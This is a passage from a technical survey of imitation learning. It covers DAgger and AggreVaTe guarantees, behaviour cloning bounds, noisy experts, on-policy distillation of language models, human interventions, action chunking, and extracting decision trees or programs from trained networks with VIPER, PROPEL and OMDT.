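After each round, AggreVaTe trains a new policy on all the examples collected so far. It can do this by fitting a model that predicts the cost of each action, and the policy then chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost. In the cliff example, the harmless steering differences now have a cost of zero, while driving off the edge has a cost of 1,000.

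The guarantee follows from the same comparison of runs that hand over to the expert one step later each time. The difference between two neighbouring runs is exactly the extra cost-to-go of the learner's action. DAgger's proof replaces this with u times the probability of disagreement, while AggreVaTe minimises the cost itself. With enough rounds of a no-regret learner, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_c,

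where ε_c is the average amount by which the best policy in the class exceeds the lowest available cost-to-go on the pooled states. The factor u has gone because ε_c already measures the damage. Since the comparison is with the cheapest action and not the expert's own choice, the learner can sometimes outperform an expert who makes poor choices.

AggreVaTe requires cost measurements, which DAgger doesn't. It also gets only one training example from each run, whereas DAgger gets one from every step. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first and refining it with AggreVaTe. In tasks such as labelling sentences, a program can often calculate the expert's cost-to-go quickly, and users of SEARN had already been doing so as a shortcut. AggreVaTe's analysis gives that shortcut a theoretical justification.

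The expert's cost-to-go can mislead a less skilled learner. Suppose a car can reach its goal by a narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe road. The expert's cost-to-go is 100 on the narrow road and 200 on the safe one. The learner's is also 200 on the safe road, but 1,000 on the narrow one because it can't stay on the road. At the junction, AggreVaTe uses the expert's costs, so it teaches the learner to take the narrow road.

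Ross and Bagnell's alternative reverses the roles. The expert drives to a random step and the learner finishes the run, so the costs reflect what the learner can do. But its guarantee is useful only if the training states resemble those that a good policy for the learner would visit. If the expert always takes the narrow road, the learner gets no practice on the safe one.

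## Choosing between recorded demonstrations and an interactive expert

DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training, while behaviour cloning needs only recordings. The classic bounds suggest that the extra labels are worth collecting on long tasks, because the gap in performance between a cloned policy and the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can do as well as interaction when the expert is deterministic, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Many real tasks don't meet all of these conditions, and the better choice depends on which one fails.

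### When recordings are enough

Instead of the error rate per step, Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the learner and the expert ever part during a whole run. A simple version of the argument covers a learner that searches a class Π of deterministic policies, |Π| in number, and picks one that matches the expert on every step of n recorded runs:

1. Let p be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. Such a policy matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn).
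2. The probability that any policy this bad or worse matches all the recordings is therefore at most |Π|e^(−pn).
3. This equals δ when p = ln(|Π|/δ)/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy parts from the expert in no more than this fraction of runs.
4. The fraction stays the same when the learner drives, because, as in the proof of the T² bound, the learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree.
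5. A run without a disagreement costs the same as the expert's. Any other run costs at most R more, where R is the range of the total cost (or reward) of a run.

The result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + R ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million policies and 1,000 recorded runs, we can be 95% confident that the learner deviates from the expert in at most 1.7% of runs, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. The horizon matters only through R. R is 1 if only finishing the lap counts for the kart. If each step can contribute a loss of up to 1, R is as large as T, and the bound grows in proportion to T.

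Most networks assign a probability to each action and never match every recording exactly. Foster and colleagues therefore analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss. At each step, this loss is the logarithm of 1/π(a|s), where a is the expert's action. Its sum over a run is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that the learner would reproduce all the expert's actions. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 99% at each of 1,000 steps would reproduce them all only 0.004% of the time, so the loss penalises small shortfalls in probability that add up over a long run. The guarantee becomes 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, which is 0.14R in the example above.

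The bound is tighter for smaller policy classes, which helps when the policy must be readable. Consider decision trees with ten tests, where each test compares one of 20 readings with one of 100 thresholds and each of the 11 endpoints holds one of five actions. The natural logarithm of the number of such trees is only about 103, so 1,000 recordings limit the chance that the learned policy departs from the expert's to about 11%. But this holds only if the class contains the expert's policy, which is less likely for small trees than for large networks.

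### How this fits with the quadratic bound

The T² theorem is still correct, but it takes the error rate ε as given, while the new argument starts from the number of recordings. The older way to connect the two used a pair of inequalities:

- With n recordings, ε is at most about ln(|Π|/δ)/n.
- The extra cost is at most RTε.

Each inequality can be tight, but for different policies. The error rate reaches its bound when a policy that errs in a run errs on every step of it, which makes the chance of diverging from the expert ε. The cost reaches its bound when each bad run contains a single ruinous mistake, in which case that chance is Tε. Chaining the inequalities assumes both worst cases at once.

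Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the learner's total loss should exceed the expert's by at most 1. With a million candidate policies, the chained bounds require about 17 million recorded runs, while directly bounding the chance that the learner departs from the expert's behavior requires about 17,000.

The quadratic dependence on T returns if the policy can follow a different rule at each step, as in forward training. With 1,000 candidate rules for each of 1,000 steps, ln|Π| is about 6,900, compared with 6.9 for a single rule shared across steps, and this restores the missing factor of T. The lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for offline methods applies to such policies. Interaction does help here. Foster and colleagues prove that a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss replaces R in the bound with the recoverability u, which saves a factor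 of up to T when mistakes are easy to repair. However, almost all practical systems share parameters across steps.

When parameters are shared, no interactive method can improve on the bound for every policy class. Suppose each run has a 1/n chance of being on ice, and the class contains only two policies, which differ only on ice. About 37% of the time, none of the n training runs is icy, whether the expert or the learner drives. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess adds up to T to the loss in an icy run. The expected extra loss is therefore up to about 0.18T/n for both cloning and DAgger, even if every single mistake is easy to repair.

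For experts that choose randomly among actions, the bound on regret shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of recordings, so halving the regret can take four times as many recordings. Foster and colleagues show that interaction can't remove this limit in general.

### Longer runs in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training clones on runs of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert but started from random weights, so the class of policies it could represent included the expert's. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total was about 1 at every run length.

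As the horizon grew, the clone's shortfall barely changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because a longer run contains more examples. These results support the theory, but the setting satisfies the theory's main assumptions almost by design.

In two other tasks, longer runs also needed a more complex policy. When a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, its shortfall rose clearly with the length of the answer. In a simple driving game, the shortfall rose slightly. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of its complexity, grew a lot with length in the bracket task and only a little in the driving game. So a shortfall that rises with length doesn't prove that mistakes are leading to further mistakes, because the policy may just be harder to learn.

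### Where an interactive expert can still save work

Sometimes the expert's behaviour is complicated at a point where it hardly matters. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows an intricate random pattern, but any deviation is easy to correct at the second step. An offline learner has to learn the pattern, which can take arbitrarily many recordings, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few labels.

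A learner with an interactive expert can also visit informative states on purpose. Foster and colleagues add to their hardest example a state that reveals which policy the expert follows. The expert never goes there, so recordings can't contain the state, and DAgger doesn't look for it, so adding it helps neither method. A learner that goes straight to it identifies the expert's policy after a few runs. Both tasks are contrived, but the practice track with a warning board at every bend poses the same problem.

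### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, the argument about whole runs and the T² theorem both fail because the learner's steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so their runs differ from the first step. The learner's performance depends instead on whether small errors grow.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances die away both without control and under the expert's control. If the learned policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state, its error when run for T steps can be at least about 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

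The proof uses two possible systems that produce identical recordings. With one choice of numbers, an error in a direction where the expert never strays changes at each step by a factor of 1.2 + a in system A and −0.95 + a in system B, where a is the strength of the learner's response to the error. System A's expert uses a = −1.2 and system B's uses a = 0.95, so each removes the error in a single step. In the other system, either response makes the error grow 2.15-fold per step. No value of a shrinks the error in both systems, because system A requires a below −0.2 and system B requires a above −0.05. Taking no action at all would be safe, but the learner also has to copy the recorded actions, and in system A those cancel the natural damping.

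An interactive expert would reveal the right response by labeling a single state with such an error. Simchowitz and colleagues focus on what can be done without interaction, and they find two remedies for stable systems. One is a richer policy. In simulations of their hard example, ordinary cloning got worse at the task during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better, and executing several predicted actions in a row helped further. Random actions beat every learned policy because this system settles on its own.

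The other solution is to collect more varied data. If the expert's recordings spread out enough around its usual path, and the expert can bring the system back to that path, plain cloning multiplies the training error by a factor that grows only in proportion to T. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, recommend adding noise during some demonstrations so that the recordings show how the expert corrects small deviations. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose.

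Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that are unstable without control and in which the error grows as 2^T no matter which policy or offline algorithm the learner uses. These are worst cases. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but its clones showed no such growth. An easy test is to push the learner slightly off course at the start of a run and watch whether the deviation shrinks.

### When no available policy matches the expert

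A learner's policy class is misspecified if it can't represent the expert's policy, for example because the network is too small, the policy must take a restricted form such as a short tree, or the learner observes less than the expert. Training with the logarithmic loss can then select a much worse policy than the best one in the class. Suppose policy A is nearly perfect but gives zero probability to an action that the expert takes once in 10,000 runs, while policy B is mediocre everywhere but gives some probability to every action the expert takes. Once the rare action appears in the recordings, A's loss becomes infinite and training selects B.

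Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that zero probabilities are not the only problem with cloning. They compare the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two are identical. Even if every policy gives reasonable probabilities, cloning can return a policy whose distance from the expert is about T times that of the best available policy, where T is the number of steps in a run. If the best distance is 0.0001 and a run has 1,000 steps, the result can be around 0.1, ignoring constants.

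Interaction doesn't remove this factor. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of losses over the steps, including the losses used in interactive imitation, can be off by a factor of order T. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator reduces the factor to a constant, but it is impractical to compute. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant for a simple family of sequence models. When there are only two possible actions, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number, though this takes more computation.

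DAgger can still be the better choice, because the Hellinger distance counts a run as different once the learner deviates from the expert, even if the deviation did no harm. With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, cloning's bound is 1,000, which is uninformative. DAgger's bound is only 1 if the expert could recover from any mistake with a loss of 1 and the error rate is just as low on the states that DAgger collects. It is therefore worth checking how easily the expert could recover from mistakes before anyone pays for labels.

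### Experts that make mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that the policy class contains the expert's policy, but at each step, with probability η, a random action replaces the one the expert intended. The learner should match the expert as it would act without these random replacements.

In recordings, a slip spoils more than one label because it also changes the states that follow. With η = 0.05, only about six runs in 1,000 get through 100 steps without a slip. Sriraman and colleagues prove that for a deterministic expert, even if the learner knows the slip rate and the distribution of the random actions, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance is, up to a constant,

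(1 + η)(1 − η)^(−(T+2)) × ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

For η = 0.05 and T = 100, the power of (1 − η) is about 187, so the guarantee requires 187 times as many recordings as without slips. For T = 200, the factor is about 31,600. In some constructed problems, every offline method needs a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the horizon.

If the learner drives and only asks the expert what to do, a slip produces one wrong label and leaves the car where it was. The corresponding factor is (1 − η)^(−2), about 1.11, for a run of any length. Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight for every policy and repeats three steps:

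1. Drive with a mixture of the policies, each used in proportion to its weight.
2. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every state visited.
3. Raise the weights of policies under which those answers were likely, allowing for the known noise.

NAIL needs on the order of T² ln|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²) runs to come within ε of the clean expert. This is a lot, but it is far fewer than an exponential number when the runs are long.

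The learner seldom knows the noise distribution. If the expert is deterministic, a variant works without this knowledge, and the number of runs it needs doesn't grow with T. It requires the expert's true action to be the most common answer in every state. For example, if the expert errs at most 20% of the time and no single wrong action accounts for more than a tenth of the errors, the right answer appears at least 80% of the time and each wrong one at most 2%. An expert who gave the same wrong answer most of the time in some state would fail this condition, and more labels would only reinforce the error in the learner.

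### On-policy distillation of language models

Developers make the same choice when they train one language model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, because the student learns to predict text that the teacher has already written. In distillation, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives supervised fine-tuning from distillation by replacing these probabilities with the one token that the teacher wrote.

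On-policy distillation is the interactive alternative. In the standard form that *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out, each round works as follows:

1. The current student writes an answer to a question.
2. At each position, the teacher receives the student's text up to that point and gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at all these positions, treating the text itself as fixed.

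Unlike DAgger, this procedure uses fresh answers in each round and doesn't pool the old ones. The idea goes back at least to ImitKD in 2020, according to *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026). The procedure gives much denser feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning, where a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which tokens lowered it. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the signal for one common version as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the signal is −1.1 and that token becomes less likely. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies a similar signal earlier in a model's training, without anyone having to check whether the answers are right.

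Sriraman and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. In the first, small models added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest, which is consistent with the theory of Foster and colleagues. The researchers then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2 and, after the first error, corrupted all the remaining ones. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing in over a million interactions, while two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. These versions differ from standard on-policy distillation mainly because the student always writes its most probable token during training instead of sampling one, which keeps random mistakes out of the text the teacher judges.

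The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model teaching a 270-million-parameter one. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at the normal sampling temperature and none at a temperature of 4, which makes its choices far more random. With the normal teacher, all the interactive methods clearly beat cloning, perhaps because the smaller model couldn't represent the larger one's policy. Only one version of NAIL learned anything from the noisy teacher. This was possible because a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities but keeps them in the same order. The experiments used small models and artificial noise, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how large models would perform.

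Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* that a teacher's feedback can also be misleading when the teacher would never have written the text itself, and can teach the student to repeat itself. They instead generate the training text from a blend of the student's and teacher's probabilities. This resembles occasionally letting the expert take control in DAgger, which freed Mario from obstacles.

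Developers may not need fresh answers in every round either. Across many teacher-student pairs, *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared the standard procedure, which regenerates the student's answers during training, with training on a fixed set of them. Regenerating the answers was often unnecessary, and it could do harm when the two models were poorly matched. Developers therefore have an option between recordings and full interaction, in which the learner acts once, the expert labels the result, and the learner trains on those labels.

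### People who take over instead of labelling

A person has trouble labelling even one lap of driving while someone else steers, whereas a teacher model can label millions of tokens. Sharing control between the person and the policy doesn't solve this. Wang and Kantor (2026) note in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that constant switching between the two can make a robot oscillate, which makes it hard for people to give good corrections.

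HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the human expert decide when to step in. The policy controls the robot until the expert sees a problem and takes over. The expert then brings the robot back to safety and returns control to the policy. Because the expert feels the effects of each correction, the labels are better. During a long takeover, however, the robot visits the states that the expert's actions lead to instead of those the learner would reach.

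The timing of an expert's corrections also affects how useful they are. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path while the supervisor waits until it is about to hit a tree. The correction teaches the robot to dodge trees but not to stay on the path. In the paper's experiments, people sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the policy would recover by itself. Late interventions were less useful for training than prompt ones, even though one might expect the extra variety to make the policy more robust.

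Their method, LfDI, uses the moments before a takeover as evidence of what to avoid:

1. After an intervention, the expert estimates how much error they had tolerated before stepping in.
2. The program compares a stretch of driving that led to a takeover with one that didn't. It assumes that the first was worse, provided that the expert was at least as tolerant at the time.
3. From many such comparisons, it learns a cost for each state and action.
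4. It retrains the policy to copy the expert where there are expert actions and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

In simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, LfDI reduced crashes without making the policy worse at its task. It only requires that people can roughly estimate their own delays afterwards.

DART avoids takeovers by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording. But someone has to choose the amount of noise, and the expert has to control a machine while the noise disturbs its movements. Wang and Kantor instead record clean corrections and add the noise afterwards on a computer. They estimate how far the policy tends to stray from the recordings, create states within that distance and pair them with actions that lead back. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a lever in a cramped engine room, this matched the best noise level found by trial and error.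 The expert in their tests was a planning program, so the predicted benefit for people is untested.

### Why robots carry out several actions per decision

The usual explanation for action chunking is that errors have fewer chances to compound when the policy makes fewer decisions. If that were the main reason for chunking, corrections from an interactive expert should make it unnecessary.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* and found a different main cause: the expert remembers things the robot can't see. For instance, a person may pause before inserting a part and know how long the pause has lasted. A robot that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell, so it may pause forever. Carrying out several actions in a row gets it past the pause.

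Researchers wrote a program that assembles a simulated table leg using only what the robot can see. Clones of this expert did best when they took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the program, the clones did best with several actions per decision, as did clones of a human operator. In three other simulated tasks, switching from human demonstrations to an expert without memory also made one action per decision work best.

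Efforts to reduce compounding error made less difference. With only 100 demonstrations, even clones of the expert without memory did best with four actions per decision, which supports the usual explanation when data are scarce. With 200 or more demonstrations, adding data only slightly changed the best number of actions per decision. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, fixed missed insertions but didn't stop the robot from endlessly realigning the leg when the expert had hidden plans, because the new corrections depended on the same hidden information.

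A longer memory raised success rates. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden plans, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions per decision reached 93.2% success. The best policy with two frames carried out six actions per decision and reached 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, increasing memory from two frames to eight raised success and lowered the best number of actions per decision from eight to two.

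With longer histories, a clone may copy the expert's last action instead of responding to the road, as de Haan and colleagues found. Zeng and colleagues had enough data and a suitable network design to avoid this, but with fewer recordings the extra frames might do harm. Memory may also not fully explain why chunks help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* suggests that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, because it learns to predict the same action from several earlier moments. Policies that acted on a single delayed observation did as well as chunked policies on one set of robot tasks but generally did worse on another. Policies that varied the delay at random matched chunked policies throughout.

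### Matching the method to the task

It is usually sensible to start with recordings, since even DAgger begins with them and a failed clone helps show what is missing. Several rows of the table may apply to one task. If the learner can't see what the expert sees, that problem needs to be fixed first, because neither recordings nor labels can make up for it.

| Feature of the task | What to try | What to check |
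|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, discrete actions, a class that contains the expert's policy, one policy for all steps | Recordings with the logarithmic loss | Whether the cost of longer runs rises faster than their length |
| A separate policy for each step | Interaction, if mistakes are repairable | The cost of one wrong action when the expert then takes over |
| Continuous actions | Varied recordings, with noise added during or after the demonstrations; interaction if the system is unstable | Whether a small push off course shrinks or grows |
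| Long runs and an expert who slips at random | Interaction | Whether the expert's most common answer in a state is the right one |
| An expert who uses memory or information that the learner lacks | Better inputs or a longer history | Whether the clone stalls, repeats itself or copies the last action |
| A policy class too limited to match the expert | A richer class; interaction if mistakes are repairable | The error rate on the learner's own states |
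| Mistakes that no one can undo | More recordings, and practice in a simulator | Whether extra labels lower the error rate at all |
| Rare situations that decide which rule is right | Stage those situations and record the expert in them | Whether the candidate rules now disagree |
| A program or network as the expert | Interaction, perhaps with a single batch of the learner's runs | Whether the expert's advice is sound in states it would never reach |
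| A person as the expert | Recordings first, then takeovers | How late the person steps in |

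## Extracting a decision tree or program from a trained network

A computer can run a trained network on any state and get its action in under a millisecond, so labeling the learner's own states, the main burden of DAgger, takes very little time. Many networks trained by reinforcement learning also estimate how much reward each action will lead to, which is more information than a label provides.

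Policy extraction means training a readable policy, such as a decision tree or a short program, to imitate a network. The readable policy is usually too simple to match the network everywhere, so it makes mistakes and reaches states the network would have avoided. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) showed in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* how much it matters to include the network's actions in those states. They searched for a short program to imitate a network that drives a simulated racing car. When they compared candidate programs with the network only on states from the network's own laps, 12 hours of search produced no program that could finish a lap. When they also queried the network about states the programs had reached, the search succeeded on both tracks.

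### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced the best-known method for extracting trees, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It adapts DAgger as follows:

1. Choose features that a person can understand, such as the position and speed of a ball, and write code that computes them in every state.
2. Run the task several times with the latest tree in control. In the first round, the network acts instead.
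3. Ask the network for its action in every state visited, and add these examples to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Give each state a weight equal to the reward that the worst possible action would lose there.
5. Draw a new training sample in which each state appears in proportion to its weight.
6. Train a decision tree on this sample.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, then return the tree that performs best in validation.

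Suppose a kart's data contain 990 states in the middle of a wide road, where the worst steering choice loses 0.01, and 10 states at the edge, where it loses 10. Weighted by these losses, the edge states total 100 and the others 9.9, so the edge states make up about 91% of the new sample instead of 1%. A tree learner that prunes rare branches will now keep the branch for the edge.

### Where the weights come from

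Let V(s) be the total reward that the network would collect from state s to the end of the run. Let Q(s, a) be the total if the learner takes action a in s and the network makes all later decisions. The loss of a tree π in state s is then

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

As in the analysis of AggreVaTe, these losses add up over a run to the tree's whole shortfall:

J(π) − J(π*) = T × (the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states that π visits).

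Standard tree learners count wrong labels and can't minimise ℓ directly. Bastani and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. If the tree agrees with the network, the loss is zero. If it disagrees, the loss is at most

w(s) = V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a).

The tree's loss is therefore at most w(s) in states where it disagrees with the network and zero elsewhere. Minimising this bound is a classification problem with each state weighted by w(s), and sampling states in proportion to w(s) has the same effect on average. Bastani and colleagues use the name Q-DAgger for DAgger with this weighted loss, and VIPER is the version for decision trees.

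When a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001 give a state a weight of 6.9, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give it a weight of 0.47. This treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters, although a network can be confident even when the choice matters little.

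With enough rounds, the bound for Q-DAgger is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_w,

plus a small term that hardly depends on T. Here ε_w is the average weighted loss of the best policy in the class on the pooled states. DAgger's bound is uTε, where ε counts all mistakes equally and u is the most that a single mistake can cost anywhere. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps earns up to 1 per step, a mistake in the worst state forfeits all 1,000, and the best available tree errs on 1% of steps. DAgger's bound is then 10,000, ten times the most that any policy could lose. If all the errors fall in states where a wrong action costs at most 1, Q-DAgger's bound is 10.

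### Two policies in a corridor

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that one can picture as a corridor. With T = 30, the corridor has squares numbered −9 to 9, and a walker starts at 0. A door at square −8 leads to a prize of 30. The right-hand end holds a prize of 30 − α (29.5 for α = 0.5), and the left-hand end holds nothing. The expert walks left to the door and goes through it. The learner can choose only between "always left" and "always right".

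Counting disagreements with the expert selects "always left", which earns 0, over "always right", which earns 29.5 of a possible 30. "Always left" disagrees once, when it walks past the door, while "always right" disagrees on every square from 0 to 8. The paper's proof gives the error rates as 1/T and 1 − 1/T, or 1 and 29 steps in 30. Both walks end after ten steps, so the exact counts are 1 and 9, which give the same ranking.

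The loss ℓ ranks the two policies correctly. Walking right has zero loss on squares 0 to 7, because the expert could still turn back and reach the door in time. The loss is 0.5 on square 8, where the next step commits the walker to the smaller prize. The average loss over 30 steps is about 0.017 for "always right" and 1 for "always left".

However, VIPER's weights would not solve this problem. Trying to go through a door that isn't there ends the run with no prize, so the worst action loses 30 on every square where either policy errs. These squares all get the same weight, and the weighted count still favours "always left". VIPER gives more weight to important states, but it penalises every wrong action in a state as if it were the worst one. AggreVaTe would choose "always right" because it trains on how much reward each action loses.

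Like DAgger's guarantee, VIPER's requires a no-regret learner, so it also doesn't cover decision trees. Bastani and colleagues call their retraining step a heuristic. The evidence for VIPER therefore comes from experiments.

### How large the trees are

The sizes below count both the tests and the endpoints of each tree.

| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
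| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The cart-pole tree needs just one test to keep the pole up while the cart moves to the right.

On Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 127 nodes to score 20 and one with 769 nodes to get a perfect score of 21. DAgger without the weights needed 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same scores. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could verify.

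Later experiments cast doubt on the value of the weights, so the evidence for weighting the learner's own states is weaker than the evidence for labelling them. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared trees of equal size on the original Atari Pong and found that those trained with and without the weights scored about the same on average. They suggest that poor reward estimates from the network, or differences in how they built and limited their trees, might explain the conflict with earlier results. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found that a simpler DAgger-style method did about as well as VIPER when the trees were small.

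### Programs found by search

A tree with a fixed action at each endpoint suits a choice between up and down, but a car's steering and acceleration vary continuously. The racing programs of Verma and colleagues therefore choose between controllers. Each controller has a target for one sensor and sets the action from three quantities: the gap between the target and the reading, the sum of recent gaps, and how fast the reading is changing. A person supplies a template saying that the program consists of such controllers joined by if-then-else conditions. The search fills in the rest:

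1. Record the network driving, and find several programs that imitate it. Start from the one that earns the most reward.
2. Let the current program drive a lap, ask the network what it would have done in each state, and add the answers to the data.
3. Try programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and keep the one closest to the network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops improving.

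One resulting program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40, in the simulator's units. The lap times were as follows:

| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
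| Program found without the network's help | 2:07.09 | No finisher |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. On the easier track, the program's conditions saved only 0.04 seconds a lap, so they contributed little to its performance there. Without the template, the search found no program that could finish a lap.

Verma and colleagues tested each network and program on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The networks crashed in all four tests, while the programs completed every race. The programs also steered much more smoothly. These differences make the programs better drivers, but they also suggest that the programs don't drive the way the networks do. The flight clones that outperformed their pilots raised the same problem.

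A network may act in ways that no short program can copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss of performance the distillation gap. Their method, PROPEL, narrows the gap by changing the teacher as well as the program. It adds a network's output to that of the current program and improves the network by reinforcement learning. This combined policy is the teacher. PROPEL then uses DAgger-style imitation to find a program that copies the teacher, and repeats the process with the new program. Because each teacher starts from a program, it tends to stay close to a policy that a program can express.

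Assuming that the cost is convex in the policy, they prove that the average extra cost over n rounds, compared with the best available program, is on the order of

σ√(1/n + ε) + β.

Here ε is the error of the imitation step, and β and σ² are the bias and variance of the estimated gradients. The imitation errors don't accumulate from round to round. In three control tasks, including the racing simulator, PROPEL significantly outperformed earlier methods of learning programs. But PROPEL keeps the teacher easy to copy during training, so the final program is weak evidence about how an ordinary network drives.

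### Small trees that maximise reward

Someone who only wants a good readable policy doesn't need to imitate anything. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, find the tree of a given size that earns the most reward, and prove that no better one exists. Their method, OMDT, turns the task into an optimisation problem with a variable x(s, a) for how often the agent takes action a in state s. Future visits count slightly less than immediate ones. The solver maximises the sum of x(s, a) times the reward for that action, subject to these constraints:

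- The agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there.
- Each internal node of the tree applies one test, and each endpoint has one action.
- x(s, a) is zero unless the tree chooses a in s.

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, using trees with at most seven tests and a limit of two hours. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches the best policy of any size. The table gives five of the results:

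| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Across 13 tasks, OMDT scored higher on eight, tied on three and scored lower on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven. Small trees were often enough. In a three-dimensional navigation task, OMDT's tree with seven tests performed as well as the best policy, which took 68 tests to copy exactly.

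Imitation can waste a small tree's few endpoints on situations the tree never reaches. In the frozen lake task, an agent crosses a grid with holes and sometimes slips sideways. The teacher often visits the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's endpoints to copy the teacher there. The agent following that tree never reached the right-hand side, and it fell into holes on the left that OMDT's tree avoided. The teacher's policy was sound for an agent that could copy all of it, like the expert's preference for the narrow road between cliffs.

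A different weakness appears with XOR, where the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. A small tree can easily represent this rule, but neither condition alone helps predict the action, so a learner that picks one test at a time, as VIPER's does, has no basis for choosing the first test. A better tree learner might fix this without giving up imitation.

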